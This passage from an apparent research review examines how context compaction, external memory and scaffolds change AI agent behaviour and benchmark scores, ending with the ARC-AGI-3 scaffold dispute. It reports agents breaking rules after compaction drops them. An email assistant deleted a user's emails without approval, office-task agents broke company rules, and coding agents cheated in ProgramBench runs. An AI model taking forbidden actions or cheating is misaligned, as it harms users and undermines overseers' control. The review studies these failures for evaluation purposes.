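Losing a rule does harm only if the agent later breaks it, as apparently happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest emails to archive or delete but not to act until told. Yue wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces that this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one "was too huge and triggered compaction". The compaction lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. This is Yue's own diagnosis, and the post doesn't include the summary.

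Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. When they repeated the 100 sessions from the same summaries but restated the instruction in the first new message, the number fell to 13. Only the reminder differed, so the missing instruction must have caused many of the deletions. The reminder didn't prevent them all, and in one session the agent asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different prompts, so they aren't fully independent.

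In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran seven models through nine simulated office tasks. Each task started with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and ended with a request that would break it. The agents never broke the rule while it was in their context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received it. To test the cause, Chen edited a summary for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back.

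Losing a rule mattered most when the model was unlikely to have learned it in training. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database. Chen's sessions were short and the summaries had tight word limits, so the 30% is not an estimate for ordinary use. When the limit was 300 words instead of 15, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

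Salle and colleagues write that cheating in ProgramBench's much longer runs began before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot have started it. Their count by model supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 cheating runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 1 of 11, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of 10. Most of the two GPT models' violations came after a summary that had dropped the rule, but their summaries dropped most rules nearly every time, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the omissions caused the violations. A better test is whether agents break a rule more often after a summary that omits it than after one that keeps it.

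| Evidence | Rule broken when the summary omitted it | Rule broken when the summary kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox sessions, Wang and colleagues | 28 of 75 (37%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Office tasks, Chen | 38% of 315 | 0% of 90 |
| ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues | 23 of 3,940 (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) |
| SWE-chat, Salle and colleagues | 7 of 24 (29%) | 26 of 137 (19%) |

(Chen's figures include runs with planted text meant to push the rule out of the summary. Each ProgramBench case is one rule over the stretch between one compaction and the next.)

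All four comparisons point the same way, but chance could easily explain the last two. The ProgramBench rates are low partly because the only rule any agent broke in these cases was the ban on internet use, and an agent can work through many compactions without needing the internet. In the inbox and office tasks, the forbidden action was the obvious next step. Losing a rule can clearly cause a violation, but how often it does so in long coding runs is unknown.

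Salle and colleagues also rescored their ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary score stayed within 0.07 of the task average however many compactions a run had. The new score fell from 0.03 below the average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. An evaluator who looked only at the ordinary score would have missed this decline. The decline doesn't show that compaction caused the cheating, because longer runs have both more compactions and more chances to cheat.

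### Rules that fade while still in the context

Keeping the full history doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow its rules either. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models eight formatting rules at the start of a scripted debugging conversation. Some were requirements, such as including an incident number, and others were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the incident number. Three of the four models with detailed results showed this pattern, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed nearly all the rules throughout. The longest conversations were about 35,000 tokens. Gamage didn't test whether compliance with other kinds of bans, such as one on revealing passwords, would fall in the same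 way.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that history length matters for other instructions too. They gave gpt-oss-120b a choice between an answer that followed the instruction and one that broke it. In the tool-use histories, it chose the compliant answer 46% of the time without any instruction and 65% with the instruction at the start of the full history. After compaction the average was 54%, but it was 98% when the instruction came directly after the summary. Compaction removed more than half of the instruction's effect, which the long history had already weakened.

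### When a scaffold removes the answer options

A scaffold can also lose part of a prompt without summarising it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which measure bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. A scaffold that alternates reasoning with tool use lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, as did one in which a second call criticises the first answer. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts for separate calls and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

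Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the calls that handled the parts rarely received the answer options, so the final call had to pick an option using work done without them. Gringras tested the effect of answer format in a separate experiment. Asking the same questions in open-ended form raised the share of safe answers by 4.8 percentage points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since multiple-choice answers were marked against an answer key and a model judged the open-ended ones.

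Gringras put the missing options back into every partial call on 200 bias and truthfulness questions, to separate the effect of their absence from the scaffold's other effects.

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
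| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 40% to 66% for three other models and none for Llama 4. Across all five models, it recovered 103 of 173 lost safe answers, or about 60%. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, which may have contributed to the recovery, but much of the apparent decline in safety came from missing text. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, opposite effects that the overall figure doesn't show. The tests used single questions rather than long tasks, so they show that a scaffold can distort a safety score but don't show what happens over hours of work.

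### What a short safety test can establish

A safety test that ends before the first compaction measures whether a model follows a rule that is still in its context. All seven of Chen's models passed such a test, and Yue's assistant passed one on the small inbox. Passing is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a long run unless the rule stays in the context, and repeated compaction makes the rule less likely to stay. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds.

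The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule is stated. Compaction caused no extra violations when Chen put the rule in the system message, which the scaffold preserved, but it raised the violation rate by 33 to 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message, a memory entry or a tool's output. Inspect's standard summaries keep the original task and OpenCode's don't, so the same short test could predict behavior in long runs fairly well in Inspect but badly in OpenCode.

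Evaluators can check this without running an agent for hours by forcing a compaction and then making a request that the rule forbids, as Chen did. They also need to use the protections of the product they are assessing, because a good result from a scaffold that stores rules separately would not carry over to a product that relies on the summary to preserve them. In Chen's main tests, reinserting the rule after every compaction brought violations back to zero and took about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect user instructions and attach them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Telling the summary writer to preserve every constraint worked less well, retaining at most 38% in the chat histories.

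## Tests of external memory and retrieval

Putting a rule back into the context after every compaction works because someone knows in advance that the rule matters. External memory is meant for details whose importance becomes clear only later.

External memory has two uses, and researchers test them differently. Within one long task, it lets an agent recover details that have left its context. To measure this, researchers run the same agent with and without external memory and compare how many facts it recalls or how many tasks it finishes. Memory also lets an agent apply what it learned in one task to the next. Researchers usually test this by comparing the agent's performance with and without wiping its memory before each task.

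### Searching a complete log

Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) tested a very simple store called GrepMem in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*. The scaffold copies every message and tool output to a plain text file. After the first compaction, the model has a summary and a tool that searches the file for a pattern of characters, such as a name or an ID number (programmers call this grep). The tool returns the matching lines, ten at a time by default, or just the number of matches.

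The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, with a 32,768-token context window. They compared GrepMem with three other methods: summaries alone, masking of old tool outputs, and a design based on MemGPT, an earlier system that gives the model a notepad, an archive and a search over old messages. They used reinforcement learning to train the model separately for each method.

| Accuracy (%) | Exact values | Log entries and counts | Recorded agent runs | Research | Research, before training |
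|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 13.9 | 6.6 | 45.2 | 38.1 | 45.2 |
| Masking | 20.7 | 6.6 | 44.9 | 34.8 | 18.6 |
| MemGPT-style | 99.9 | 50.0 | 45.4 | 39.9 | 34.4 |
| GrepMem | 97.4 | 95.3 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

(All columns but the last give results after training.)

The first two columns come from ContextBench, which gives an agent between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records before asking 24 questions about them. A short summary can't hold thousands of exact values, so the methods that discard text were bound to do badly. The MemGPT-style agent could also search everything it had read but got only half of the log questions right. A likely reason is that its search counts matching messages, each of which can hold many log entries, whereas GrepMem counts matching lines. Two stores with the same contents can therefore produce very different scores.

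The recall result is solid, but the evidence that a log improves research is weak. In the research sessions, the agent investigates three questions at once and compacts its context about 25 times. GrepMem scored 8.8 points higher than summaries alone after training, but 4.3 points lower before it. The summary agent's score fell from 45.2% to 38.1% during training, and it had been 42.9% at the evaluation just before the reported one. The trained GrepMem agent finished less than two points above the untrained summary agent. GrepMem also had a slightly larger budget, because up to ten replies that only searched the log didn't count as steps.

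The methods in the table scored within 1.2 points of each other on questions about recorded agent runs, and GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens as summaries did. Many of these questions are about causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve.

### Recalling a fact and finishing a task

The question in a recall test identifies what the agent should look for, but a task usually doesn't. Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026) argues that most memory benchmarks test only retrieval, so a good result doesn't show that the agent performs better. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* by testing the same stored facts with direct questions and with requests that depended on a fact without asking for it, such as drafting an email to "my gym". Accuracy was lower on the requests across the memory systems they tested. Most of the wrong replies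 still looked complete. The agent left a placeholder, omitted the detail or used a similar one, and asked the user in only a minority of the wrong replies.

A high score on a recall test is a poor guide to whether an agent can finish a task. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) describes Scroll, a memory system from Alibaba that keeps a complete log and holds tool outputs as variables in a running Python session. The model writes code to search and filter this material, and only what the code prints enters the context. The six models tested with Scroll scored between 88.8% and 94.8% on LongMemEval, a recall test that asks about roughly 50 past conversations. They scored between 22.7% and 86.7% on the largest version of LOCA, where an agent must use tools to bring a simulated workspace into a required state. Kimi-K2.7 scored 92.0% on LongMemEval and 32.0% on LOCA, though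 LOCA is also harder in ways unrelated to memory.

Lin and colleagues report that Scroll beat the best published LOCA result by 37.4 points. That result came from a different model, MiniMax M3, so the gap says little about the memory system. Their comparison with a single model, Qwen3.8-Max, is more informative:

| Tasks completed (%) | 128,000-token environment | 256,000-token environment |
|---|---|---|
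| Summaries | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Search over removed history | 88.0 | 66.7 |
| Tool outputs kept as variables (CodeAct) | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Scroll | 89.3 | 86.7 |

Every score is a multiple of 1/75, so the test probably had 75 tasks. If so, Scroll beat CodeAct by one task in the larger environment, in a single run. Letting the agent search removed history also led to just one more completed task than giving it summaries. Nearly all the improvement came from keeping bulky tool outputs out of the context from the start, which CodeAct does without Scroll's log.

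The log mattered far more for recall. On BEAM, a test with conversation histories of ten million tokens, replacing the original records with summaries cut Scroll's score from 73.1 to 19.9. Lin and colleagues also report that Scroll beat the best published memory system by 5.1 points, but they took the rival scores from other developers, who used different models. Changing only the model moved Scroll's score by as much as 15 points.

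Letta (2025), a company that makes memory software for agents, suggested judging memory by an agent's results on long tasks such as Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. *REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with better controls. At each compaction, a trained network turns the old history into at most 4,096 vectors, which the model reads after the summary as if they were extra tokens. The agents with and without these vectors used the same model, scaffold (Codex), prompts, budget and compaction rule. Both could search the exact history, so the experiment measures what the vectors add to a summary and a searchable log.

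| Score (%) | Model | Without vectors | With vectors | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | Qwen3.8-27B | 35.5 | 45.3 | 5 |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | Qwen3.8-27B | 33.4 | 41.0 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9 | 76.4 | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.3 | 87.6 | 1 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0 | 77.0 | 1 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.9 | 89.0 | 1 |

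The gains on AutomationBench and JobBench are the most reliable because they are several times larger than the variation between runs. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the gains there are four tasks for Qwen and three for GLM. On Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp, the agents with vectors also got 18% to 30% fewer repeated tool outputs, as one would expect if they made better use of what they had learned.

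The agent tests lack a control that adds an equal amount of ordinary text. Xia and colleagues ran that control only on a test of summarising documents with citations, where the extra text made no difference and the vectors raised the score from 39.8 to 43.4. Evaluators who can send a model only text can't use the method. Still, the results suggest that summaries and search miss some of the useful information in the history.

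### Carrying lessons to later tasks

A benchmark that tests learning across tasks needs problems that return in a new form, so that an agent can reuse a method but not an old answer. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) builds such a test from ARC, a collection of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. Each of 25 puzzles appears eight times, with a new grid each time and usually with other puzzles in between. The agent can request up to eight examples and gets eight attempts. The penalty is one point for each example or wrong answer, and a total of 16 for a failure, however it happens.

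The score compares three costs. Write *M* for the cost of the agent with memory, *W* for the cost of the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle, and *P* for the cost of perfect memory, which pays what the wiped agent pays the first time a puzzle appears and nothing afterwards. The share learned is

*L* = (*W* − *M*) / (*W* − *P*).

The denominator is the learnable budget, the most that any memory could save. For example, if the wiped agent uses 30% of the maximum, the agent with memory uses 20%, and an agent with perfect memory would use 5%, then *L* is (30 − 20)/(30 − 5), or 0.4. A negative value means that the agent did worse with memory than without it.

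Lenton and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna in three public scaffolds, prime-agent, hermes-agent and OpenClaw, at three levels of reasoning effort. With the scaffolds' ordinary prompts, memory saved at most 1.7% of the maximum cost, for reasons that differed by scaffold. In prime-agent, a note is kept after a session ends only if the model marks it as global, which GPT-6 Luna never did. OpenClaw never moved a memory into the file it loads at the start of each session, although its memory search wasn't configured in these runs. Hermes-agent loaded saved skills on 524 of 525 returns to a puzzle, but the skills mostly held general advice on method, and the returns cost about as much as they did without memory.

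At low effort, hermes-agent also saved some files about particular puzzles. When a puzzle with such a file came back, the agent solved it 52% of the time, compared with 81% on other repeats. Hermes-agent reviews its work and updates its files only after ten or more rounds of tool use, so it was probably more likely to write about hard puzzles. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that the files did harm.

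The agents' instructions greatly affected the results. When Lenton and colleagues asked the agents to save anything that might help later, the share learned ranged from −0.22 to 0.50. OpenClaw now wrote dozens of notes named after puzzles, but in its surviving logs it opened the right note only 1 of the 329 times a puzzle returned. The researchers then told the agents to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the examples, save it in a named folder and run it first when the puzzle returned. The share learned rose to between 0.17 and 0.62.

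Some of that improvement came from checking programs against examples, which prevents wrong answers even the first time and does not depend on memory. To separate the two effects, Lenton and colleagues gave the same instructions to agents whose memory they wiped. Keeping the programs reduced the cost by a further 7.6% to 13.3% of the maximum.

Two other experiments suggest that saved information often helps less than it could because the agent doesn't see the relevant parts. In prime-agent, GLM-5.3 Flash saved a written rule for all 25 puzzles, but the scaffold displayed at most six entries, chosen before the puzzle was known. Of the 154 times the agent returned to a puzzle that had a saved rule, the rule was displayed 40 times. The agent used 10.6% of the maximum on those 40 returns and 23.7% on the other 114. In the second experiment, Qwen3.5-9B worked from programs and notes that GLM had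 written. On a final test with new grids for the same puzzles, its cost was 34% lower than the wiped agent's when it had to find the files itself, and 64% lower when all 71 files were in its prompt.

Qwen showed no measurable saving on 100 new puzzles, even with every file in its prompt. The only reliable saving from memory on new puzzles was about 8%, for GLM. Training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM's play saved 29%. The stored material mostly helped with problems the agent had already seen and did little to make it better at solving new ones.

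These puzzles also suit stored programs unusually well because each has an ID and a rule that never changes, while ordinary tasks rarely repeat so exactly. Lenton works for a company that builds agent systems, but that company made none of the three scaffolds. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills failed to load in the experiments, but results did not differ significantly in reruns with GLM and Qwen where the skills worked.

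### Memory over many sessions

Facts that a user mentions in passing are harder to store than a fixed rule, because they change and become more alike. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems on simulated work lasting 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens in all. They used six scenarios, such as research notes and project decisions, and measured several kinds of decline. The table gives results for five of the systems with GPT-6 Luna.

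| Memory system | Facts no longer stored (%) | Accuracy lost on facts still stored (points) | Changed facts answered with an old value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over raw passages | 0 | 37 | 54 |
| Notes the model edits itself | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Memory rewritten to a fixed size | 97 | 17 | 4 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 22 | 85 |
| SimpleMem | 0 | 11 | 9 |

A store that keeps everything loses no facts, but similar entries and old versions accumulate and make the right one harder to retrieve. If the model keeps rewriting its memory instead, the memory stays current but loses facts that never changed. No system was best on every measure.

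When a model writes its own memory, the choice of model matters as much as the memory design. Self-edited notes lost 76% of the facts with the older GPT-4o mini, compared with 9% with the newer model. For search over raw passages, the accuracy loss was the same with either model, because a stronger model can't use a passage that the search doesn't return.

After 30 sessions, Zhu and colleagues also replaced the model that maintained the memory. This hardly affected stores of raw text, but for one memory that rewrites itself, it raised the share of stored facts that went missing by up to 64 percentage points compared with a run that kept the original model. Upgrading the model can therefore make an agent worse at work it was already doing.

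### Figures from companies that sell memory tools

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, released alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29%, and that combining clearing with a memory tool improved it by 39%. If both are relative gains over the same baseline, adding the memory tool improved performance by about 8% over clearing alone (1.39/1.29 ≈ 1.08). In a separate 100-turn web search test, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed when the context filled up.

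Anthropic sells the service that includes these tools, and its announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, the baseline score or a margin of error. Without the baseline, a 39% relative gain could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 60% to 83%. It is also unclear whether the baseline agents in the first test stopped when their context windows filled. If they did, that would account for much of the gain from clearing. Anthropic also tuned a later memory feature against internal benchmarks, according to its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

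Letta's private benchmark, Context-Bench V2, compares how well models use and maintain an agent's memory. Each test starts with an agent, modelled on Letta's own, that already has notes, files and skills. GLM-5.2, which does well on coding benchmarks, was among the weakest at writing memories and at following instructions stored in them. If that result is right, a scaffold that relies on memory will suit some models much better than others, and could change their ranking.

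The benchmark compares models, so it can't show how much memory adds to a score or whether Letta's scaffold is better than another. Outsiders can't rerun the private tasks, and Letta promotes its own scaffold alongside the results. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the conversations and was also one of the models tested.

### When memory raises or lowers a score

Memory raises an agent's score when the agent needs specific information again, can't easily get it elsewhere, and has it in context before acting. ContextBench is designed to create these conditions. The returning puzzles met them only after the agents had instructions on what to save and where to look.

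Memory helps little when another source supplies the same information. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, every agent could search the original records behind the questions, and GrepMem's additional log raised the score by less than one point over summaries. In coding, an agent's own files can supply the information, which may be why saving the full history to disk brought no gain in Salle and colleagues' controlled test. Memory also has no effect if the agent never opens it, or if it holds only advice the model would have followed anyway.

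Memory can lower a score in several ways. It may replace text that would have fitted in the context. A strong model given the full 122,000-token history answered nearly all of Zhu and colleagues' questions, and most of the memory systems answered fewer. Memory may also return an outdated value or a similar fact about something else. Managing it can also distract from the task. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 10.8 points lower on research with the MemGPT-style memory than with plain summaries. Hermes-agent ran code about two times per puzzle with its memory and 8 to 15 times without it, although its final cost did not change measurably.

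Adding a memory tool to an evaluation is not enough to bring out a model's best performance. Evaluators can check the run logs to see whether the agent opened the relevant entry before acting, then repeat the run with the memory wiped to see whether the entry made a difference. Zhu and colleagues write that developers still mostly test agents as if they had just started. Such tests miss both what an agent would gain from earlier jobs and the errors that would accumulate in its memory.

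## ARC-AGI-3 under two ways of carrying context

A notes file or a searchable log helps only if the agent saves the right things and later looks them up. Keeping the model's private reasoning from one step to the next doesn't depend on the agent doing either. In 2026, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, each tested a model with and without its earlier reasoning kept, and with two ways of handling a history that had grown too long. Scores changed more than in any other documented test of context handling. At one setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with one scaffold and 98.0% with the other.

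### The games and the scoring

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games that the foundation designed not to resemble any existing game. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and on each turn it presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules that the agent should have worked out earlier.

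The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who were also new to the game. As the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines it, the score for a completed level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the agent's number of actions and *h* is the median number among the people who finished that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets 25%. The scaffold stops an agent that has used five times the baseline, and the agent gets nothing for that level or any later one. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the total and the first a fifteenth. A game's score can't exceed 100%, so an agent gains very little by playing faster than people do. Reasoning doesn't count as an action.

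The baseline leaves out people who got stuck, so an average person scores well below 100%. OpenAI estimates that person's score at 48%, based on the foundation's records of human play.

The foundation has published 25 of the games. It uses a semi-private set of 55 to test commercial models through their APIs (the interfaces that let outside software send requests to a model) and reserves the other 55 for a competition.

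Forgetting hurts an agent's performance unusually badly in these games. A coding agent can open its files to see what it has done, but the official ARC-AGI-3 tests give the model no tools or files, so whatever it has learned about a game's rules has to be in its context.

### What the official scaffold discarded

The official instructions are a few lines long and end with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The reply is the model's visible text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. On the next turn, the model could see its earlier moves and the brief comments beside them, but not the plans and conclusions that led to those moves.

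The scaffold also truncated the history, dropping the oldest messages once it exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit leaves room for at most 42 pictures. The sixth level of vc33, one of the public games, takes a person about 50 actions. An agent could lose the start of such a level from its history before finishing it, and would already have lost the earlier levels.

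Before OpenAI looked at the scaffold, ARC Prize had attributed low scores to weaknesses in the models. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays from May 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The models often noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a general rule, and winning one level didn't help them with the next. GPT-5.5 in particular kept switching between theories of the game without settling on one.

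A model that has to rebuild its theory from short comments on every turn would look much the same. The original diagnosis may still be right. The replays of GPT-5.5 came from a special mode that prompted it to describe its thinking more explicitly, so it may have had more information to work from than in the scored runs. But OpenAI reported no rerun of GPT-5.5 with its reasoning kept, so the share of its failures caused by the scaffold is unknown.

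### OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI rebuilt the scaffold on its own Responses API and changed two settings. The new version retained private reasoning from turn to turn and replaced truncation with compaction. Its limit was 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, which makes little difference because OpenAI's models use about one token per character for the grids.

On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. The 25-point increase is equivalent to completing slightly more than six additional games at the human baseline. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

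Sol's official score at the time was 7.8%, on the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set it beside the 38.3% from the public games, which makes the effect of the two settings look nearly five-fold when it was just under three-fold. There is no simple way to convert one score into the other, because the foundation's statements about the two sets conflict. Its paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's two scores with the official scaffold fit the paper, since the public score is higher.

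OpenAI reports that it turned on retained reasoning first and compaction second, and that each one helped, but the only figure it gives is for both together. To measure their separate effects, an experimenter would need to test four conditions: neither setting, each one alone, and both.

Retained reasoning seems the more likely source of the token savings, because it affects every turn, whereas truncation matters only after the history has filled up. OpenAI also noticed that Sol spent less time thinking before each move once it no longer had to interpret the game again. The two effects may not be additive, because retained reasoning takes up space, and a scaffold that kept it and still truncated would drop old observations sooner. Compaction could therefore help more with retained reasoning than without it.

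### ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had tested its own model on games that anyone can download. In September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation ran the comparison itself on the semi-private set, using the newer GPT-6 Astra. Its results, published in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, cover two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The foundation ran both at all six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

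| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost | Difference in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
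| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The adapter did better at every effort level and cost less. The six adapter runs cost about $118,000 in total, and the six standard runs about $240,000. Of the 480 pairings of a game with an effort level, including the public games, Astra solved 167 with both scaffolds. It used 49% fewer tokens on those with the adapter.

The foundation's policy is to use a single run rather than average several, so small differences in the table mean little. With the adapter, high effort scored 99.9% and max effort 98.6%, but that gap is too small to show that high effort is better. The differences between the scaffolds are far too large, and too consistent over six levels, to be due to chance.

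Reasoning effort seems to matter a great deal with the standard scaffold, where scores span 45 points, and hardly at all with the adapter, where they span about three. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra at max effort without the adapter by 34 points.

Part of this contrast comes from the ceiling on the score. The lowest adapter result is only 3.3 points short of 100%, or less than two games out of 55, so more effort could raise it very little. The scoring also hides differences in how many actions Astra used. At max effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. If a lower effort level had needed 40% more actions than max effort, Astra would still have used fewer than the typical person, and its score would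 probably have stayed close to 100%.

Effort still seems to have made a difference, since with the adapter, the run with no reasoning effort cost 35% more than the run at max. Astra probably took more actions in that run, and each action requires another call that reads the history, but the foundation doesn't break the costs down. These games were too easy for Astra to show whether effort raises the score when the model keeps its reasoning. Harder games would show that.

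With the standard scaffold, the model has to use effort on every turn to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes and to write notes that will be good enough for the next turn. Astra had become skilled at writing these notes. It invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules connecting them and the moves it still planned to make. A score from this scaffold therefore measures both how well a model writes notes to itself and how well it works out unfamiliar games.

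In the bottom two rows of the table, Astra unexpectedly did much better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), a gap equivalent to nearly ten games. This is possibly because a model with no private reasoning does any thinking in its visible reply, which the scaffold can carry forward, while a model at low effort thinks in private and then loses the result. The foundation didn't test this explanation, and each figure comes from one run.

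If the "none" setting switches private reasoning off, as its name implies, the adapter had no reasoning to retain in the last row's run, yet it still raised the score by 61.5 points. Compaction, or some other difference in how much of the history each scaffold carries, would have to account for nearly all of that gain. This run is the closest thing to a separate test of the two settings, but it is only weak evidence that retained reasoning doesn't explain everything, because the standard scaffold of September may have kept less of the history than the one OpenAI examined in July.

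### The dispute over the fair test

The foundation originally argued against giving models any help from a scaffold on its official leaderboard because it worried that people would write their own knowledge of the games into the software. It had hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games and then tested those scaffolds on the rest. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. The foundation concluded that such scores reflect the effort of the scaffold's designers more than the intelligence of the model.

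That is a good argument against scaffolds made for the benchmark, but it doesn't apply to retained reasoning or compaction, which contain nothing about the games. After OpenAI published its results, François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, still ruled out custom-made scaffolds but had no objection to general settings that every API user can turn on, according to The Decoder. Using different settings for different providers creates what Chollet called "a potential parity issue", which is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

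The foundation still defends the minimal scaffold as a shared standard. Every model gets the same interface and all the information it needs to solve each game, and must decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to win under those conditions. The shared interface also has a practical advantage over the adapter, which preserves reasoning that is hidden from the foundation, so outsiders can't check what a provider's software carries from one turn to the next.

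OpenAI argues that evaluators should test models the way developers train and deploy them. It trains its models to reason privately before they reply, keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. A scaffold that deletes the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions that it didn't encounter in training and that users of those products don't encounter either. Li and colleagues found that how well a model tolerates compaction depends on its training, which makes this argument more plausible.

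OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because Claude Opus 5 had just taken the official record with 30.2%. But the foundation's own runs of Astra later showed an even larger effect. The comparison with people also favours OpenAI's position, because human testers could remember why they made their last move, and a scaffold that deletes the model's reasons puts it at a disadvantage they didn't have.

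Neither principle is as simple as it sounds. A minimal interface isn't neutral if it suits some models better than others, and one that keeps only visible text favours models that put more of their thinking in that text. The Decoder also describes a disagreement over whether the foundation had accessed OpenAI's models through an older API that lacked features already present in Anthropic's.

Testing a model as its developer deploys it is difficult because deployment keeps changing. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces an experimental Codex feature that keeps notes across context windows and lets the model search earlier windows. OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks, partly because repeated summaries lose details. An adapter based on compaction would then no longer match Codex.

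The foundation decided to report both results and label the scaffold used for each. This is sensible because the two scores measure different things. The standard score shows how well a model plays when it must write down everything it will need, and the adapter score shows how well it plays with the memory its developer built for it. The adapter score is the better guide to what Astra can do.

OpenAI's announcement put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and explained in a footnote that Astra had used the other scaffold. As TNW argues, the like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, with the scaffold held fixed. The newer model therefore accounts for 54.9 of the 92.1 points between the two headline figures. The remaining 37.2 came from changing Astra's scaffold and moving from max to high effort. The split might be different if Sol had also played the semi-private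 games with the adapter.

### Other models and other tasks

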